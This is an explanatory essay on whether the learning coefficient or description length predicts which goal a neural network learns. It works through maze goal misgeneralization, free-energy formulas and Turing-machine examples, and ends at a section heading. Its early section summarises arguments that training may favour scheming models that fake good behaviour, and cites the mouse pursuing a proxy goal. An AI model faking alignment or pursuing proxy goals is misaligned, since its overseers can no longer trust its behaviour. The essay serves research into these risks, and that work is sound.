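# Testing whether the learning coefficient or description length predicts which goal a neural network learns

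## The two complexity measures and the question they answer differently

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function fits a set of examples, or until an agent it controls collects as much reward as it can. There are usually *competing solutions*, which fit the training data equally or almost equally well but behave differently on other inputs. In the survey *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) asks which of the many algorithms that fit the data is the one that training selects. A common answer is "the simplest", which has two formal versions. One measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. The other uses the learning coefficient, a quantity from the statistical theory of neural networks that describes how much the weights can vary while still implementing the rule.

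A simulated mouse moves through mazes and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese, which lies in the top-left corner of every training maze. The designer wants the mouse to reach the cheese, so that is the *intended goal*. Reaching the top-left corner is a *proxy goal*, a different aim that earns similar reward in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls mazes of this kind "non-distinguishing" levels. If the mouse can get to the corner, a shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese. If it cannot, it earns nothing under either goal, whatever it does. The reward therefore carries no information about which goal the mouse has learned, however many of these mazes it runs. The reward can reveal the difference only when the cheese lies somewhere else that the mouse can reach, because a corner-seeking mouse may then walk to the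 corner and stay there.

### Why arguments about learned goals turn to simplicity

*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the proxy goal. Training reward cannot explain it, since both goals earn the same reward, so the cause must be the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) note in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that Langosco and colleagues, in their 2022 work on the problem, mainly suggested a bias towards simplicity. In an open grid without walls, for example, heading for the corner is intuitively simpler than seeking the cheese. A mouse that heads for the corner can ignore the cheese and move up or left in every cell, while a mouse that seeks the cheese has to work out where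 it is.

The same reasoning appears in arguments about far more capable systems. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes the general worry that training could produce a simple but misaligned solution instead of a complex but aligned one. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines the claim that training favours models that fake good behaviour. One argument for the claim is that very many goals could motivate such faking, so training could arrive at any of a wide range of simple ones. Evan Hubinger, whose version Carlsmith discusses, measures simplicity by the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language.

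Carlsmith doubts that the effect is large. A capable model already has concepts such as "honesty" or "reward", and a goal need only point to one of them. If a model held 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient pointer to an average one would take at most about 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-weight model. He offers this as an intuition pump, and it relies on a toy picture in which a network stores its goal in a separate slot. Still, it shows that the argument requires a numerical estimate, which depends on the complexity measure used.

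Carlsmith also warns against using "simple" to mean "more probable before training". The claim that networks tend to learn simple goals would then be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. A simplicity measure is useful for prediction only if we can compute or estimate it without first looking at which goal the network learned.

### Description length

The *description length* of a rule is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that computes it in a stated language. Its theoretical form is *Kolmogorov complexity*, where the language is that of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. If K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a rule, the matching prior, meaning the weight the rule has before any data arrive, is

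2^(−K).

Each extra bit halves a rule's starting weight, so a rule that takes ten fewer bits than its competitor starts with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much.

The prior is closely related to the Solomonoff distribution, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) takes as its starting point. This distribution gives a string of data the summed weight of all programs whose output begins with that string, where a program of length ℓ has weight 2^(−ℓ). Summing matters because a rule whose shortest program is slightly longer than another rule's can still have more total weight if it has many programs near that length. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* bases its main objection to Kolmogorov complexity on this point, arguing that having many codes is another way of being simple. A program-based measure of simplicity can therefore use either the length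 of a rule's shortest program or the total weight of all its programs.

The experimenter must also choose a description language. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a fixed translation program, so changing the language shifts every description length by at most a constant. Theorists often drop this constant. Carlsmith is unsure when that is safe, and the mouse example supports his doubt. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are both short. In a language with a built-in command for finding an object, the cheese goal might take a handful of symbols. In a language with only grid coordinates, the cheese goal needs a search routine, while the corner goal does not. The constant can easily exceed the difference in length between two such goals, so changing the language can reverse their order. An experimenter therefore has to fix the language before training and,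 ideally, check that the ranking holds in other languages.

The evidence that networks favour short descriptions is indirect. Carlsmith cites work by Mingard and colleagues in which untrained networks with random weights implement simple functions more often than complicated ones. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the rival theory, granted in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that some papers suggest a bias for low Kolmogorov complexity, but he did not think they establish it.

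### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from the weights rather than from programs. The *loss* is a number that says how badly a network with given weights fits the data. Take a setting of the weights where the loss is at a local minimum, and ask what volume of nearby weights has a loss no more than ε above that minimum. As ε goes to zero the volume shrinks, and for the smooth (analytic) loss functions of the theory it follows the law

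V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the *learning coefficient*, m is its multiplicity, which is usually a minor correction, and c is a constant. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, which is what "simpler" means in this theory.

Two networks, each with a single weight x and a minimum loss of zero at x = 0, illustrate the law. The first has loss x², which is at most ε when x lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. The second has loss x⁴, which is at most ε when x lies between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. When ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸, the first interval shrinks a hundredfold, from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the second shrinks tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02.

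If the loss near the minimum is a sum of squares, one for each of d weights, then λ = d/2. Statisticians call such models regular. Murfet's example has ten weights but only eight squares, so two weights can change without affecting the loss, and λ = 8/2 = 4. *Degeneracy* is this freedom to change weights near a solution with little or no effect on the loss. It lowers λ, and neural networks have a great deal of it. In cases like Murfet's, λ is half the effective number of parameters, so it is close to what Carlsmith calls "parameter simplicity", the number of weights a network uses to encode an algorithm. This relationship fails for the x⁴ network, which uses its one weight but has λ = 1/4 instead of 1/2.

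The multiplicity matters for a loss such as x²y², which is zero on the x-axis and the y-axis and positive everywhere else. When both weights are between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is at most ε is 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε). Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and the logarithm appears because the two axes cross.

The learning coefficient at one setting of the weights is called the *local learning coefficient* (LLC). Researchers usually cannot derive it for a real network, so they estimate it by sampling nearby weights and recording how far the loss rises on average. The LLC depends on the architecture, the data distribution and the particular weights that implement the rule, whereas description length depends only on the rule and the language used to describe it. "Reach the corner" has one description length in a given language, but its LLC can differ between two architectures, or between two sets of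 weights in the same architecture.

The learning coefficient also measures only how fast the interval shrinks as ε decreases, not its length at a given ε. If the first network had the much shallower loss 0.0001x², its λ would still be 1/2, but its interval would have length 200√ε. That is ten times as long as the x⁴ network's interval at ε = 10⁻⁴, equal to it at 10⁻⁸, and shorter only below that. The ranking by λ holds once ε is small enough, and the threshold depends on the constants c, which λ leaves out.

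### The free energy formula

The volume matters because of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior over all possible weights and, as data arrive, multiplies the prior weight of each setting by how well it fits. The result is the *posterior*, the probability distribution over weights after seeing the data. With n training examples and an average training loss Lₙ(w) at the weights w, the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−n·Lₙ(w)). A competing solution occupies a region of weight space, and the posterior weight of the region is the sum, strictly the integral, of these contributions. Minus the logarithm of that sum, before normalization, is the region's *free energy* F. Low free energy means high posterior probability. Watanabe's formula gives its size when n is large:

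F ≈ n·L + λ log n,

where L is the training loss at the best weights in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The full version also subtracts (m − 1) log log n and leaves a remainder that stays bounded as n grows.

The term n·L measures accuracy. It grows in proportion to the data, so with enough data even a small difference in loss outweighs any difference in complexity. The term λ log n measures complexity. It arises, roughly, because weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have almost no posterior probability after n examples. The remaining weights, whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, have a volume of about (1/n)^λ by the volume law, and minus the logarithm of that volume is λ log n. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives the same split differently, by writing the free energy as the expected total training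 loss under the posterior plus the divergence between posterior and prior, which measures how far the data have moved the learner from where it began.

If two solutions have exactly the same loss, the accuracy terms cancel and λ determines which one the posterior favors. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection, Watanabe's term. For the networks with losses x² and x⁴, the ratio of posterior weights is almost exactly one to ten with n = 10,000 examples and one to a hundred with a hundred million. The advantage of a lower λ therefore grows as n raised to the difference in λ, whereas the advantage of a shorter description is constant. A ten-bit difference in description length gives a factor of 1,024 at any n. A difference of 1/2 in λ gives a factor of 10 at a hundred examples and matches the ten bits only at about a million.

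Competing solutions rarely have exactly equal training loss, and the difference is called the *loss gap*. If the simpler solution fits slightly worse, it can hold most of the posterior while n is small and lose it as n grows. The amount of data at which the preferred solution changes is the *critical sample size*, n*. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning Turing machine programs, describes a wrong machine with a small λ that dominates a correct one at small to moderate n. It also notes that the lower-order terms may be significant. This matters for experiments because the formula is exact only in the limit. The bounded remainder contains the prior and the constant c, and at ten thousand examples log n is only 9.2, so differences in the constants can outweigh a difference of one or two in λ.

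For agents that learn from reward, Elliott and colleagues replace the loss with *regret*, which is how much less reward the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) earns than the best policy. The formula has the same form, but n is the number of episodes of experience and the *regret gap* replaces the loss gap. Their theorem requires a condition that holds, for example, when the environment has no randomness and the network can represent the best policy. An open grid with a mouse and a piece of cheese has no randomness.

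### Two kinds of code length

"Description length" has a second use, and confusing the two would spoil an experiment. The *minimum description length principle* scores a model by the length of a message that sends the data in two parts, first the weights and then whatever the weights fail to predict. Weights are real numbers, so the sender has to round them, and more data requires finer rounding. The *parameter code length* is the number of bits needed to state the weights precisely enough for n examples.

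For a regular model the right spacing is about 1/√n. Each weight then takes about ½ log n to encode, which is about 10 bits at a million examples and 13 at a hundred million if the weight ranges over an interval of length one. Encoding d weights takes (d/2) log n. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extended the calculation to models with degeneracy. They proved that a two-part code exists whose excess length, compared with a code built from the true data distribution, is λ log n to leading order. Their code gives short codewords to distributions that fill a large volume of weight space, because the sender can specify those with less precision.

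Parameter code length is thus the same quantity as the complexity term in the free energy formula. An experimenter who compresses two trained networks and finds that training tends to favor the more compressible solution has evidence for the learning coefficient but none for Kolmogorov complexity, which does not depend on the amount of training data. The program for "reach the corner" is the same length after ten examples as after a billion.

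| | Description length | Parameter code length | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | shortest program for the rule | bits to state the weights precisely enough | how fast the volume of good weights shrinks |
| Depends on | the rule and the language | architecture, data distribution, weights, n | architecture, data distribution, weights |
| Penalty at n examples | fixed | about λ log n | about λ log n |

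Troiani and Murfet bounded the code length that the Solomonoff distribution gives to n samples. Their bound includes both kinds of complexity, as an additive constant for describing the statistical model and a term in which λ multiplies log n. The constant describes a whole family of distributions, such as everything that one architecture can express, so it is not the description length of one competing rule.

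Description length remains the real rival to the learning coefficient, though whether the two really differ has been disputed. Murfet told Filan that what the Bayesian posterior favours is "not even like description length", though he allowed that the two roughly agree when the loss is a plain sum of squares. In his note *Simple versus Short*, he explains that two programs of equal length that fit the data equally well can have different learning coefficients if one of them still gives the right output when the machine misreads a symbol of its code. A preference for short programs doesn't distinguish between them, but the Bayesian posterior puts more weight on the one that tolerates errors.

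### What an experiment can observe

The simplest test is to see which of the competing solutions the network learns. Researchers train it on data that both solutions fit, then observe its behaviour on inputs where the solutions differ, for instance by moving the cheese away from the corner. This distinguishes the two accounts only if the solution with the shorter description has the higher learning coefficient. If the corner goal is simpler by both measures, a mouse that runs to the corner is evidence for some kind of simplicity bias but doesn't favour either account.

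The sample size at which the network switches from one solution to another can help distinguish the two accounts. Both allow a simpler but slightly less accurate solution to win at first and lose later, but they predict different critical sample sizes because the description-length penalty is fixed while the learning-coefficient penalty grows with log n. An experimenter can vary n, or the size of the loss gap, and compare the observed switch with each prediction. If the two solutions have exactly equal loss, neither account predicts a switch once the data are plentiful.

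The outcome can also vary between runs that differ only in their *seed*, the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 seeds at each of twelve settings of their cheese task. At one setting, some runs passed through an intermediate policy that heads for the corner and takes the cheese only if it is on the way, while others went straight to seeking the cheese. A single run is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns, and the result to report is the share of seeds that end in each solution. How that share relates to the posterior is unsettled, because networks learn by gradient descent and not by Bayes' rule. The share would still distinguish the two measures if it changed with λ while description length stayed fixed, or with description length while λ stayed fixed.

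## Where theory makes the two measures agree and where it pulls them apart

An experiment needs competing solutions that the two measures rank in opposite orders. Such pairs are hard to find because a simple rule often has both a short program and a low learning coefficient (λ). Researchers have proved or sketched several results that relate a form of code length to λ. The assumptions and gaps in these arguments suggest where the ranking can be reversed.

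### The code length that matches λ

The two measures match most closely in a theorem by Urdshals and colleagues about a two-part code. The sender first transmits a probability distribution that the network can express, then the n training examples in a code suited to that distribution. Under the theorem, the code's excess length, or *redundancy*, is λ log n to leading order.

A network's weights vary continuously, so it can express infinitely many distributions, and no finite codebook lists them all. Sender and receiver therefore agree on a finite grid, fine enough that every distribution the network can express lies within ε of a grid point. "Within ε" means that coding with the grid point costs at most ε extra per example on average, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The codeword for a grid point p has length

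log (Vol(W) / V_p(ε)),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole weight space and V_p(ε) is the volume of the weights whose distribution lies within ε of p. A distribution that fills a quarter of weight space gets a codeword of two bits, and one that fills a thousandth gets about ten.

A finer grid has a benefit and a cost. A grid point within ε of the true distribution wastes up to ε per example, or nε in total, while its codeword has a length of about λ log(1/ε) by the volume law. The sum nε + λ log(1/ε) is smallest at ε = λ/n, where its derivative n − λ/ε is zero. Urdshals and colleagues let ε shrink as a/n for a constant a, which has the same effect, and obtain

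redundancy = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for terms that stay bounded as n grows. For the one-weight networks with losses x² and x⁴, where λ is 1/2 and 1/4, the leading term is 6.6 and 3.3 bits at ten thousand examples, and 13.3 and 6.6 bits at a hundred million.

This result depends largely on the choice of codewords, because the volume that defines λ also sets their length. The receiver also already has the architecture, so the message doesn't have to specify how the network computes anything, and its length is a parameter code length, not a description length. Still, the theorem justifies using compressibility to check estimates of λ, and the two mostly moved together in the Pythia family of language models.

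An experimenter should also check that the theorem's conditions hold. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, the network must be able to express that distribution exactly, and no outcome may have a probability below some fixed minimum. A maze agent breaks the independence condition while it learns, because its current policy affects what it sees next. The theorem also shows only that some code achieves this length, and doesn't rule out a shorter one.

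If a corner-seeking network and a cheese-seeking network make exactly the same moves in every training maze, they express the same distribution over the training data. A single codeword then covers both, because V_p(ε) adds up the weights of both kinds. As ε shrinks, the region with the lower learning coefficient comes to dominate that sum, so the λ in the theorem is the smaller of the two local learning coefficients. This agrees with the general fact, cited in *Programs as Singularities*, that the global coefficient is the minimum of the local ones. To compare the two goals, an experimenter therefore has to measure the volume around each solution separately.

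### Networks as bounded programs

Program length could still matter if the network itself can act as a computer that runs programs. Lucius Bushnaq's *Proof idea* (2025) sketches an argument that Bayesian learning on certain networks is a version of *Solomonoff induction* limited to programs of bounded length, running time and memory. Solomonoff induction predicts new data from the Solomonoff distribution's weighted mixture of programs. Its main guarantee is that its total prediction error, over any number of examples, exceeds the unavoidable randomness in the data by at most the length of the shortest program that generates them.

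The limits weaken the guarantee because the program that generates the data may be too slow to be in the mixture. Bushnaq therefore compares the learner with an "efficient predictor", a program that is small and fast enough and predicts well enough. The learner's total error is at most the efficient predictor's error plus its length. He assumes that such a program exists for the data, which is plausible for many real problems but not guaranteed.

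A uniform prior can favor short programs without anyone building in that preference. If a machine reads strings of exactly 100 bits and ignores everything after the end of the program, a 20-bit program has 80 bits of padding. That means 2⁸⁰ strings run it, while only 2⁷⁰ strings run a 30-bit program. If all strings are equally likely, the shorter program has 1,024 times the prior probability, the same ratio that the prior 2^(−K) gives. Bushnaq's idea is that a uniform prior over weights behaves the same way. If some weights store the text of a program, a shorter program leaves more of them free to take any value. This freedom is degeneracy, which lowers λ.

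*Proof idea* splits the argument into six claims. Bushnaq regarded the claim about ordinary Solomonoff induction as a small variation on textbook results, and he thought the limits on length, time and memory were manageable. Another claim is that transformers and recurrent networks are equivalent to a bounded universal machine, provided the transformer feeds its output back into its input for many steps. Some proofs of this kind existed, though he said they had minor problems. The final claim, that Bayesian learning on such networks is bounded Solomonoff induction, was supposed to follow immediately.

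When he later gave an explicit bound, its constants were large. Let f be the number of bits per weight, d the width of the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, S the number of weights needed to build the simulated universal machine, and K the program length in bits. The excess error, in bits, was at most about

f·S + f·(9/2 + 5d/2)·K,

plus a constant. With d = 100, each bit of program takes 254.5 weights, and with 16-bit weights that comes to 4,072 bits of weight specification for one bit of program. Bushnaq called the construction inefficient and thought the factor could come down to one, but he had no proof.

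For an experimenter, the size of the factor matters less than the fact that the formula is an upper bound. If two goals differ by ten bits in program length, their bounds differ by 40,720 bits, but the actual error for either goal can lie anywhere below its bound, so the goal with the higher bound can have the lower error.

Bushnaq later became more doubtful about the general claim. His definition of a "network" covers any family of functions with adjustable weights, including polynomials, and he doubted that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like a prior over programs. He had first expected that the ability to simulate a bounded universal machine would be enough. When he tried to prove this for transformers that write out intermediate steps, he found that large values of the unused weights can switch on parts of the network that were supposed to be idle. This is a central gap in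 the padding argument, which needs the unused weights to be free.

The same follow-up contains a bound that needs no universal machine. It uses the volume of weights whose predictions match those of a good predictor to within ε on every possible input, not just on average over the training data. That volume is never larger than the corresponding volume for the training data alone, so the resulting complexity term should be at least as large as λ. The difference matters for learned goals because λ describes how much the weights can vary while the agent keeps behaving well in training mazes, not how much they can vary while it still seeks the cheese in every maze.

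### Constant terms and log n terms

In the comments under *Proof idea*, Murfet objected to the final claim. He began with a Bayesian learner with a countable list of hypotheses, such as all programs. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the learner's total excess error is at most log(1/w), however many examples it sees. If w = 2^(−K), the bound is K bits, which is Solomonoff's guarantee.

For a continuous family with d weights and no degeneracy, the corresponding bound is roughly

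log(1/w) + (d/2) log n,

where w is now the prior density at the true weights, and the formula leaves out terms that do not grow. With degeneracy, λ takes the place of d/2. Program length can still influence w, but w affects only a constant, while λ multiplies a term that grows with n. Murfet concluded that Kolmogorov complexity is central to Solomonoff induction only because the hypotheses there are countable. He saw no clear reason to care more about the constant than about the growing term.

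The growing term eventually dominates, but this can take very many examples. A λ advantage of 1/2 needs about a million examples to match ten bits of program length. An advantage of 5 needs only four, and one of 1/4 needs about a trillion, far beyond any small maze experiment. Murfet's point therefore establishes which measure dominates in the limit, but an experimenter with a few thousand examples still has to work out which term is larger.

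Bushnaq replied that his bound multiplies program length by f, the number of bits per weight, so program length is not just a constant. For real-valued weights, he expected f to become (log n)/2, the length of a weight in the parameter code. Program length would then multiply log n, as λ usually does. He called this an upper bound, since a transformer may have a simpler way of making a prediction than simulating a universal machine and running a program on it. Murfet summarized the likely result as something like λ ≤ K, and Bushnaq agreed that it had been misleading to call λ "sort of" Kolmogorov complexity.

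An inequality of this kind makes the two measures agree only partly. A short program guarantees a λ below some limit, but a low λ does not require a short program. The limit also contains factors such as the 254.5 weights per bit above, so a rule with a slightly shorter program can still have the higher λ. Both kinds of exception are useful to an experimenter, and the second is harder to rule out when the factor is looser.

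Numerical precision can also change the comparison. Murfet agreed that a real network has finitely many weight settings and that the posterior would reflect this given enough data. If the weights are spaced 2^(−f) apart, a rough calculation gives a threshold of n ≈ 2^(2f), or about 65,000 examples for eight-bit weights. Beyond it, there would be enough data to fit the weights more finely than their spacing allows. The complexity penalty then stops growing with log n and becomes fixed, as it is for programs. Murfet allowed that Solomonoff's theory might apply more directly to networks trained at very low precision, so a test of λ should use weights precise enough to keep n well below this threshold.

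### What unused and reliable code does to λ

Turing machines are the only setting where both measures have been worked out for the same object. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) treats a Turing machine as a table. For each combination of current state and symbol under the head, a row gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. With N symbols and M states, the table has NM rows.

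Programs are discrete, so they have no nearby weights and no λ. Clift and colleagues make the space continuous by allowing every entry in a program's table to be a probability distribution. A universal machine runs the table and draws a fresh sample from the relevant distribution each time it reads an entry. An ordinary program is a table in which every distribution puts all its probability on one value. With N symbols and M states, the table has NM rows. Each row has N − 1 free numbers for the written symbol, M − 1 for the next state and two for the direction (left, right or stay), which makes N + M per row and NM(N + M) in the whole table.

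Let c be the smallest number of rows (symbols used times states used) with which a machine can solve the task. This is their version of Kolmogorov complexity, and for tasks that consist of printing a string it agrees with the usual one up to a constant factor. They prove that

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c.

The reason is similar to the padding argument. A machine that solves the task in c rows never uses its other rows, so their entries can take any value without affecting the loss. Only the c(M + N) numbers in the rows it uses can matter, and each adds at most 1/2 to the learning coefficient. In this setting, unused storage adds nothing to the learning coefficient, which Bushnaq could not establish for transformers.

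Clift and colleagues tested a task called detectA, which is to decide whether a string of A's and B's contains an A. The table has three symbols (blank, A and B) and two states, so it has six rows and 30 free numbers. Without degeneracy, λ would be 15. Near one of the solutions, 14 of the numbers can vary without changing the output, so λ is at most (30 − 14)/2 = 8. Sampling gave an estimate of 8.1 (standard deviation 3.5) for strings of at most seven letters and 3.2 (standard deviation 1.2) for strings of at most ten. The shortest program for "contains an A" did not change. The drop is consistent with λ depending on the inputs, but the estimates are too noisy to prove it, and Clift and colleagues presented them only as rough values.

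The bound counts rows, whereas λ also depends on how the machine uses each row. *Programs as Singularities*, by Murfet and William Troiani, studies this in programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program still gives the right answer on every training input when up to C of the universal machine's readings of the table go wrong. A wrong answer then needs at least C + 1 errors, so if each error has a small probability x, the probability of a wrong answer is at most of order x^(C+1). The loss behaves like the square of that probability. A program that corrects nothing can therefore have a loss like x² near the exact code, while one that corrects single errors has a loss no steeper than x⁴. The two one-weight networks described earlier have losses of these forms, with λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4.

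For many entries the result is

λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1)),

where J is the set of errors that can occur, d_J is the number of free numbers that describe them, and λ_J is the learning coefficient when everything outside J stays fixed. With C = 0 this is the usual limit of half the number of parameters, and correcting single errors halves it. In one machine for detectA, 24 of the 30 possible kinds of error never change the output when they occur alone, at least when the machine runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters. The limit for those 24 is 24/4 = 6 instead of 12.

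The set J is necessary because no program can correct every error. If the last reading, which determines the final state, goes wrong, the program has no step left to repair it. Murfet and Troiani therefore make no claim about λ in their September 2026 revision when all errors are possible. A simple estimate partly fills this gap. The probability of a wrong answer rises at most in proportion to the noise in an additional entry, so each free number outside J can add at most 1/2 to λ.

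By this estimate, a longer program can have a lower λ. Take a program with 40 free numbers and no degeneracy, so that λ = 20. A second program runs the same code three times and outputs the majority answer. An error in reading the code affects only one run, so C = 1 and the 40 numbers contribute at most 10. If the voting routine adds 12 numbers with no protection against errors, they contribute at most 6, and the longer program has λ ≤ 16. The posterior then puts more weight on the longer program when n is large, although any preference for short programs favors the shorter one.

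By the same calculation, the trick fails if the program stores three copies of its code and runs each copy once. The protected part would then have 120 free numbers, and its limit would be 120/4 = 30, higher than the plain program's 20. Error correction reduces λ in the earlier example because the program reuses the same code, which makes it more reliable but slower. Whether gradient descent similarly favors error correction in neural networks is unknown. Murfet has suggested looking at "backup heads", components of transformers that take over when another component fails.

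The Turing machine results also depend on the choice of universal machine. *Programs as Singularities* describes one that recognises part of a particular program and looks up the answer instead of running it. Errors in that part of the code then have no effect, so the program's λ can change even though the program has not. Description length has a similar problem, since it depends on the choice of language. In an experiment on neural networks, the architecture plays the role of the universal machine, and the experimenter fixes it by building the network. The experiment doesn't fix the description language, so the description-length prediction is easier to adjust after the fact.

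### Skalse's objection

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, argued that λ need not have anything to do with simplicity in the ordinary sense. His example was a model with 15 weights that can express polynomials up to the fourth degree and satisfies all the assumptions of singular learning theory. He argued that its weights are set up so that after a single training example, the value 1 at x = 1, it will tend to favour functions that a person would consider less plausible guesses. One participant in the discussion summarised the claim as x⁴ having a lower λ than x², although x² has the lower Kolmogorov complexity. Here x² and x⁴ are functions that the model learns, not losses as in the earlier examples.

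Murfet said he was not sure, without working it out, which function had the lower λ in Skalse's model, but he granted that models with this property exist. One with a single weight a is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = [1 − a + a(1 − a)²]·x² + a·x⁴.

The model computes x² at a = 0 and x⁴ at a = 1. The training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, where x² and x⁴ agree, so both fit perfectly. At x = 2 they give 4 and 16. For other values of a, the model's error at x = 1 and x = −1 is a(1 − a)², and the squared error is a²(1 − a)⁴. Near a = 0 the squared error is close to a², so x² has learning coefficient λ = 1/2. Near a = 1 it is close to (1 − a)⁴, so x⁴ has λ = 1/4. As the number of examples n increases, the posterior comes to favour x⁴ by a factor that grows as n^(1/4), which is 10 at n = 10,000, apart from a constant.

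If the term a(1 − a)² in the square brackets becomes a²(1 − a), the model still gives x² at a = 0 and x⁴ at a = 1, but the two learning coefficients swap and the posterior favours x². The functions, their shortest programs and the training data are the same in both models, and only the way the weight enters the function has changed. Skalse said it is a mistake to speak of the λ of a function, because the same function can have a high λ in one model and a low one in another.

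Murfet's reply was that λ was never supposed to measure the complexity of a function independently of the model. He described Kolmogorov complexity as the cost of specifying a machine, and the learning coefficient as the cost of refining weights that are already almost right. The volume law makes this exact. Halving the tolerated loss from ε to ε/2 multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so it takes about λ bits to say which part of the old region the new one occupies. Getting from a tolerance of ε to a smaller tolerance η takes about

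λ log₂(ε/η)

bits. To make the loss a million times smaller costs about 10 bits if λ = 1/2 and about 5 if λ = 1/4.

As Murfet noted, this calculation leaves out how hard it is to find the almost-right weights. Description length could matter here, since a rule that takes up little of the weight space is hard to reach even if it is easy to refine. The free energy includes this initial difficulty in its constant terms. An experiment that compares two solutions at moderate n therefore measures the difficulty of reaching a region combined with the difficulty of refining within it. A small λ shows only that the refinement is easy.

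Murfet and Skalse disagreed less than it first seemed. Murfet accepted that singular learning theory does not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. He thought the theory reduces that question to why networks have a low λ on such data, and Skalse agreed that this reduction is not trivial. Skalse thought it more promising to study directly which functions the weights of a network tend to produce. He also called his own polynomial model pathological and expected λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks. For feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers once, he expected a bias towards functions with small circuits rather than short programs. Bushnaq similarly suggested in *Proof idea* that λ is related to program length for recurrent networks and to circuit size for simple feedforward ones.

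The objection is effective against the claim that λ explains why networks generalise, but weaker against the claim that λ predicts what they learn. Another participant pointed out that if networks learned solutions with a low λ and not those with a short program, the learning coefficient would be the better theory. Skalse replied that networks typically learn functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, since otherwise they could not generalise. That argument holds only if the two measures disagree on those functions. If they are as closely correlated in networks as he expected, a network's success at generalising is evidence for both.

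### Features that can reverse the ranking

An experimenter who needs a pair of solutions with opposite rankings can look for one of these features:

- Repeated steps. Whether 1,000 bits contain an odd number of ones is a short loop in a programming language, but a circuit of two-input gates needs 999 gates for it. The same question about 30 arbitrarily chosen bits needs only 29 gates, but a program must list which bits they are, which takes about 190 bits. The two rules agree on any training set in which the other 970 bits always contain an even number of ones. In a feedforward network the rule with the shorter program would probably have the higher λ. Gradient descent is bad at learning this kind of rule, so a real experiment would need an easier one with the same structure.
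- Error correction through reuse. A program that runs the same code three times and takes the majority answer is longer than a program that runs it once, but it can have a lower λ.
- Clauses that training never tests. "Reach the cheese, unless the walls are green, in which case go to the corner" has a longer description than "reach the cheese". If no training maze has green walls, weights that serve only the exception have no effect on the loss and do not raise λ. A small saving elsewhere in the network is then enough to give the longer rule the lower λ.
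- The way weights enter the function. In the one-weight model above, changing a(1 − a)² to a²(1 − a) reverses the order of x² and x⁴ by λ and leaves their descriptions alone.
- Operations that the architecture supplies. A convolutional network, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image, can find the cheese with one detector. A fully connected network may need a separate detector for each position. The description lengths of the cheese goal and the corner goal are the same for both networks, but the order of their learning coefficients need not be, and even the width of a layer can affect λ.

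## Writing down the two predictions as numbers before training

Suppose an experimenter has picked two competing solutions, A and B, and has a learning coefficient and a description length for each, with A simpler by both measures. Three differences determine the predictions: Δλ, the amount by which B's learning coefficient exceeds A's; ΔK, the number of extra bits in B's description; and ΔL, the loss gap, which is positive if B fits the training data better. Estimating λ in a trained network is a separate problem, so the values below are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.

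### Equal loss: odds that grow and odds that stay flat

If A and B have the same loss, the n·L terms of the free energy formula cancel, which leaves

odds of A against B = C · n^Δλ,

where C collects the constants. In *Programs as Singularities* the cancellation is exact. Two Turing machines that answer every possible training input correctly have the same loss on every dataset, not just on average, so chance differences between samples cannot favor either of them.

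Under description length, A's starting weight is 2^ΔK times B's. Both solutions give the data the same probability, so the odds keep that value at any n:

odds of A against B = 2^ΔK.

Converting bits to odds requires no special assumption about programs. Urdshals and colleagues note that any code in which no codeword is the beginning of another defines a probability distribution that gives a codeword of ℓ bits probability 2^(−ℓ).

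With Δλ = 0.5, ΔK = 5 bits and C set to 1, the predictions are:

| Training examples n | Learning coefficient | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 316 to 1 | 32 to 1 |

The two accounts give the same prediction at a thousand examples, so repeating runs at that size cannot distinguish them, but their predictions differ by a factor of ten at a hundred thousand. The experimenter therefore needs at least two sample sizes, preferably far apart. With several sizes, even a pair of goals that both measures rank in the same order is informative, because only one account predicts that the odds depend on n.

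These odds would still be hard to measure. At 32 to 1, B has 3% of the posterior, and at 316 to 1 it has 0.3%. If the share of seeds that learn B matched its share of the posterior, a hundred runs would produce about three B's under one account and most likely none under the other. Pairs whose odds stay between about 1 to 10 and 10 to 1 over the range of n are much easier to test.

### Unequal loss: the critical sample size

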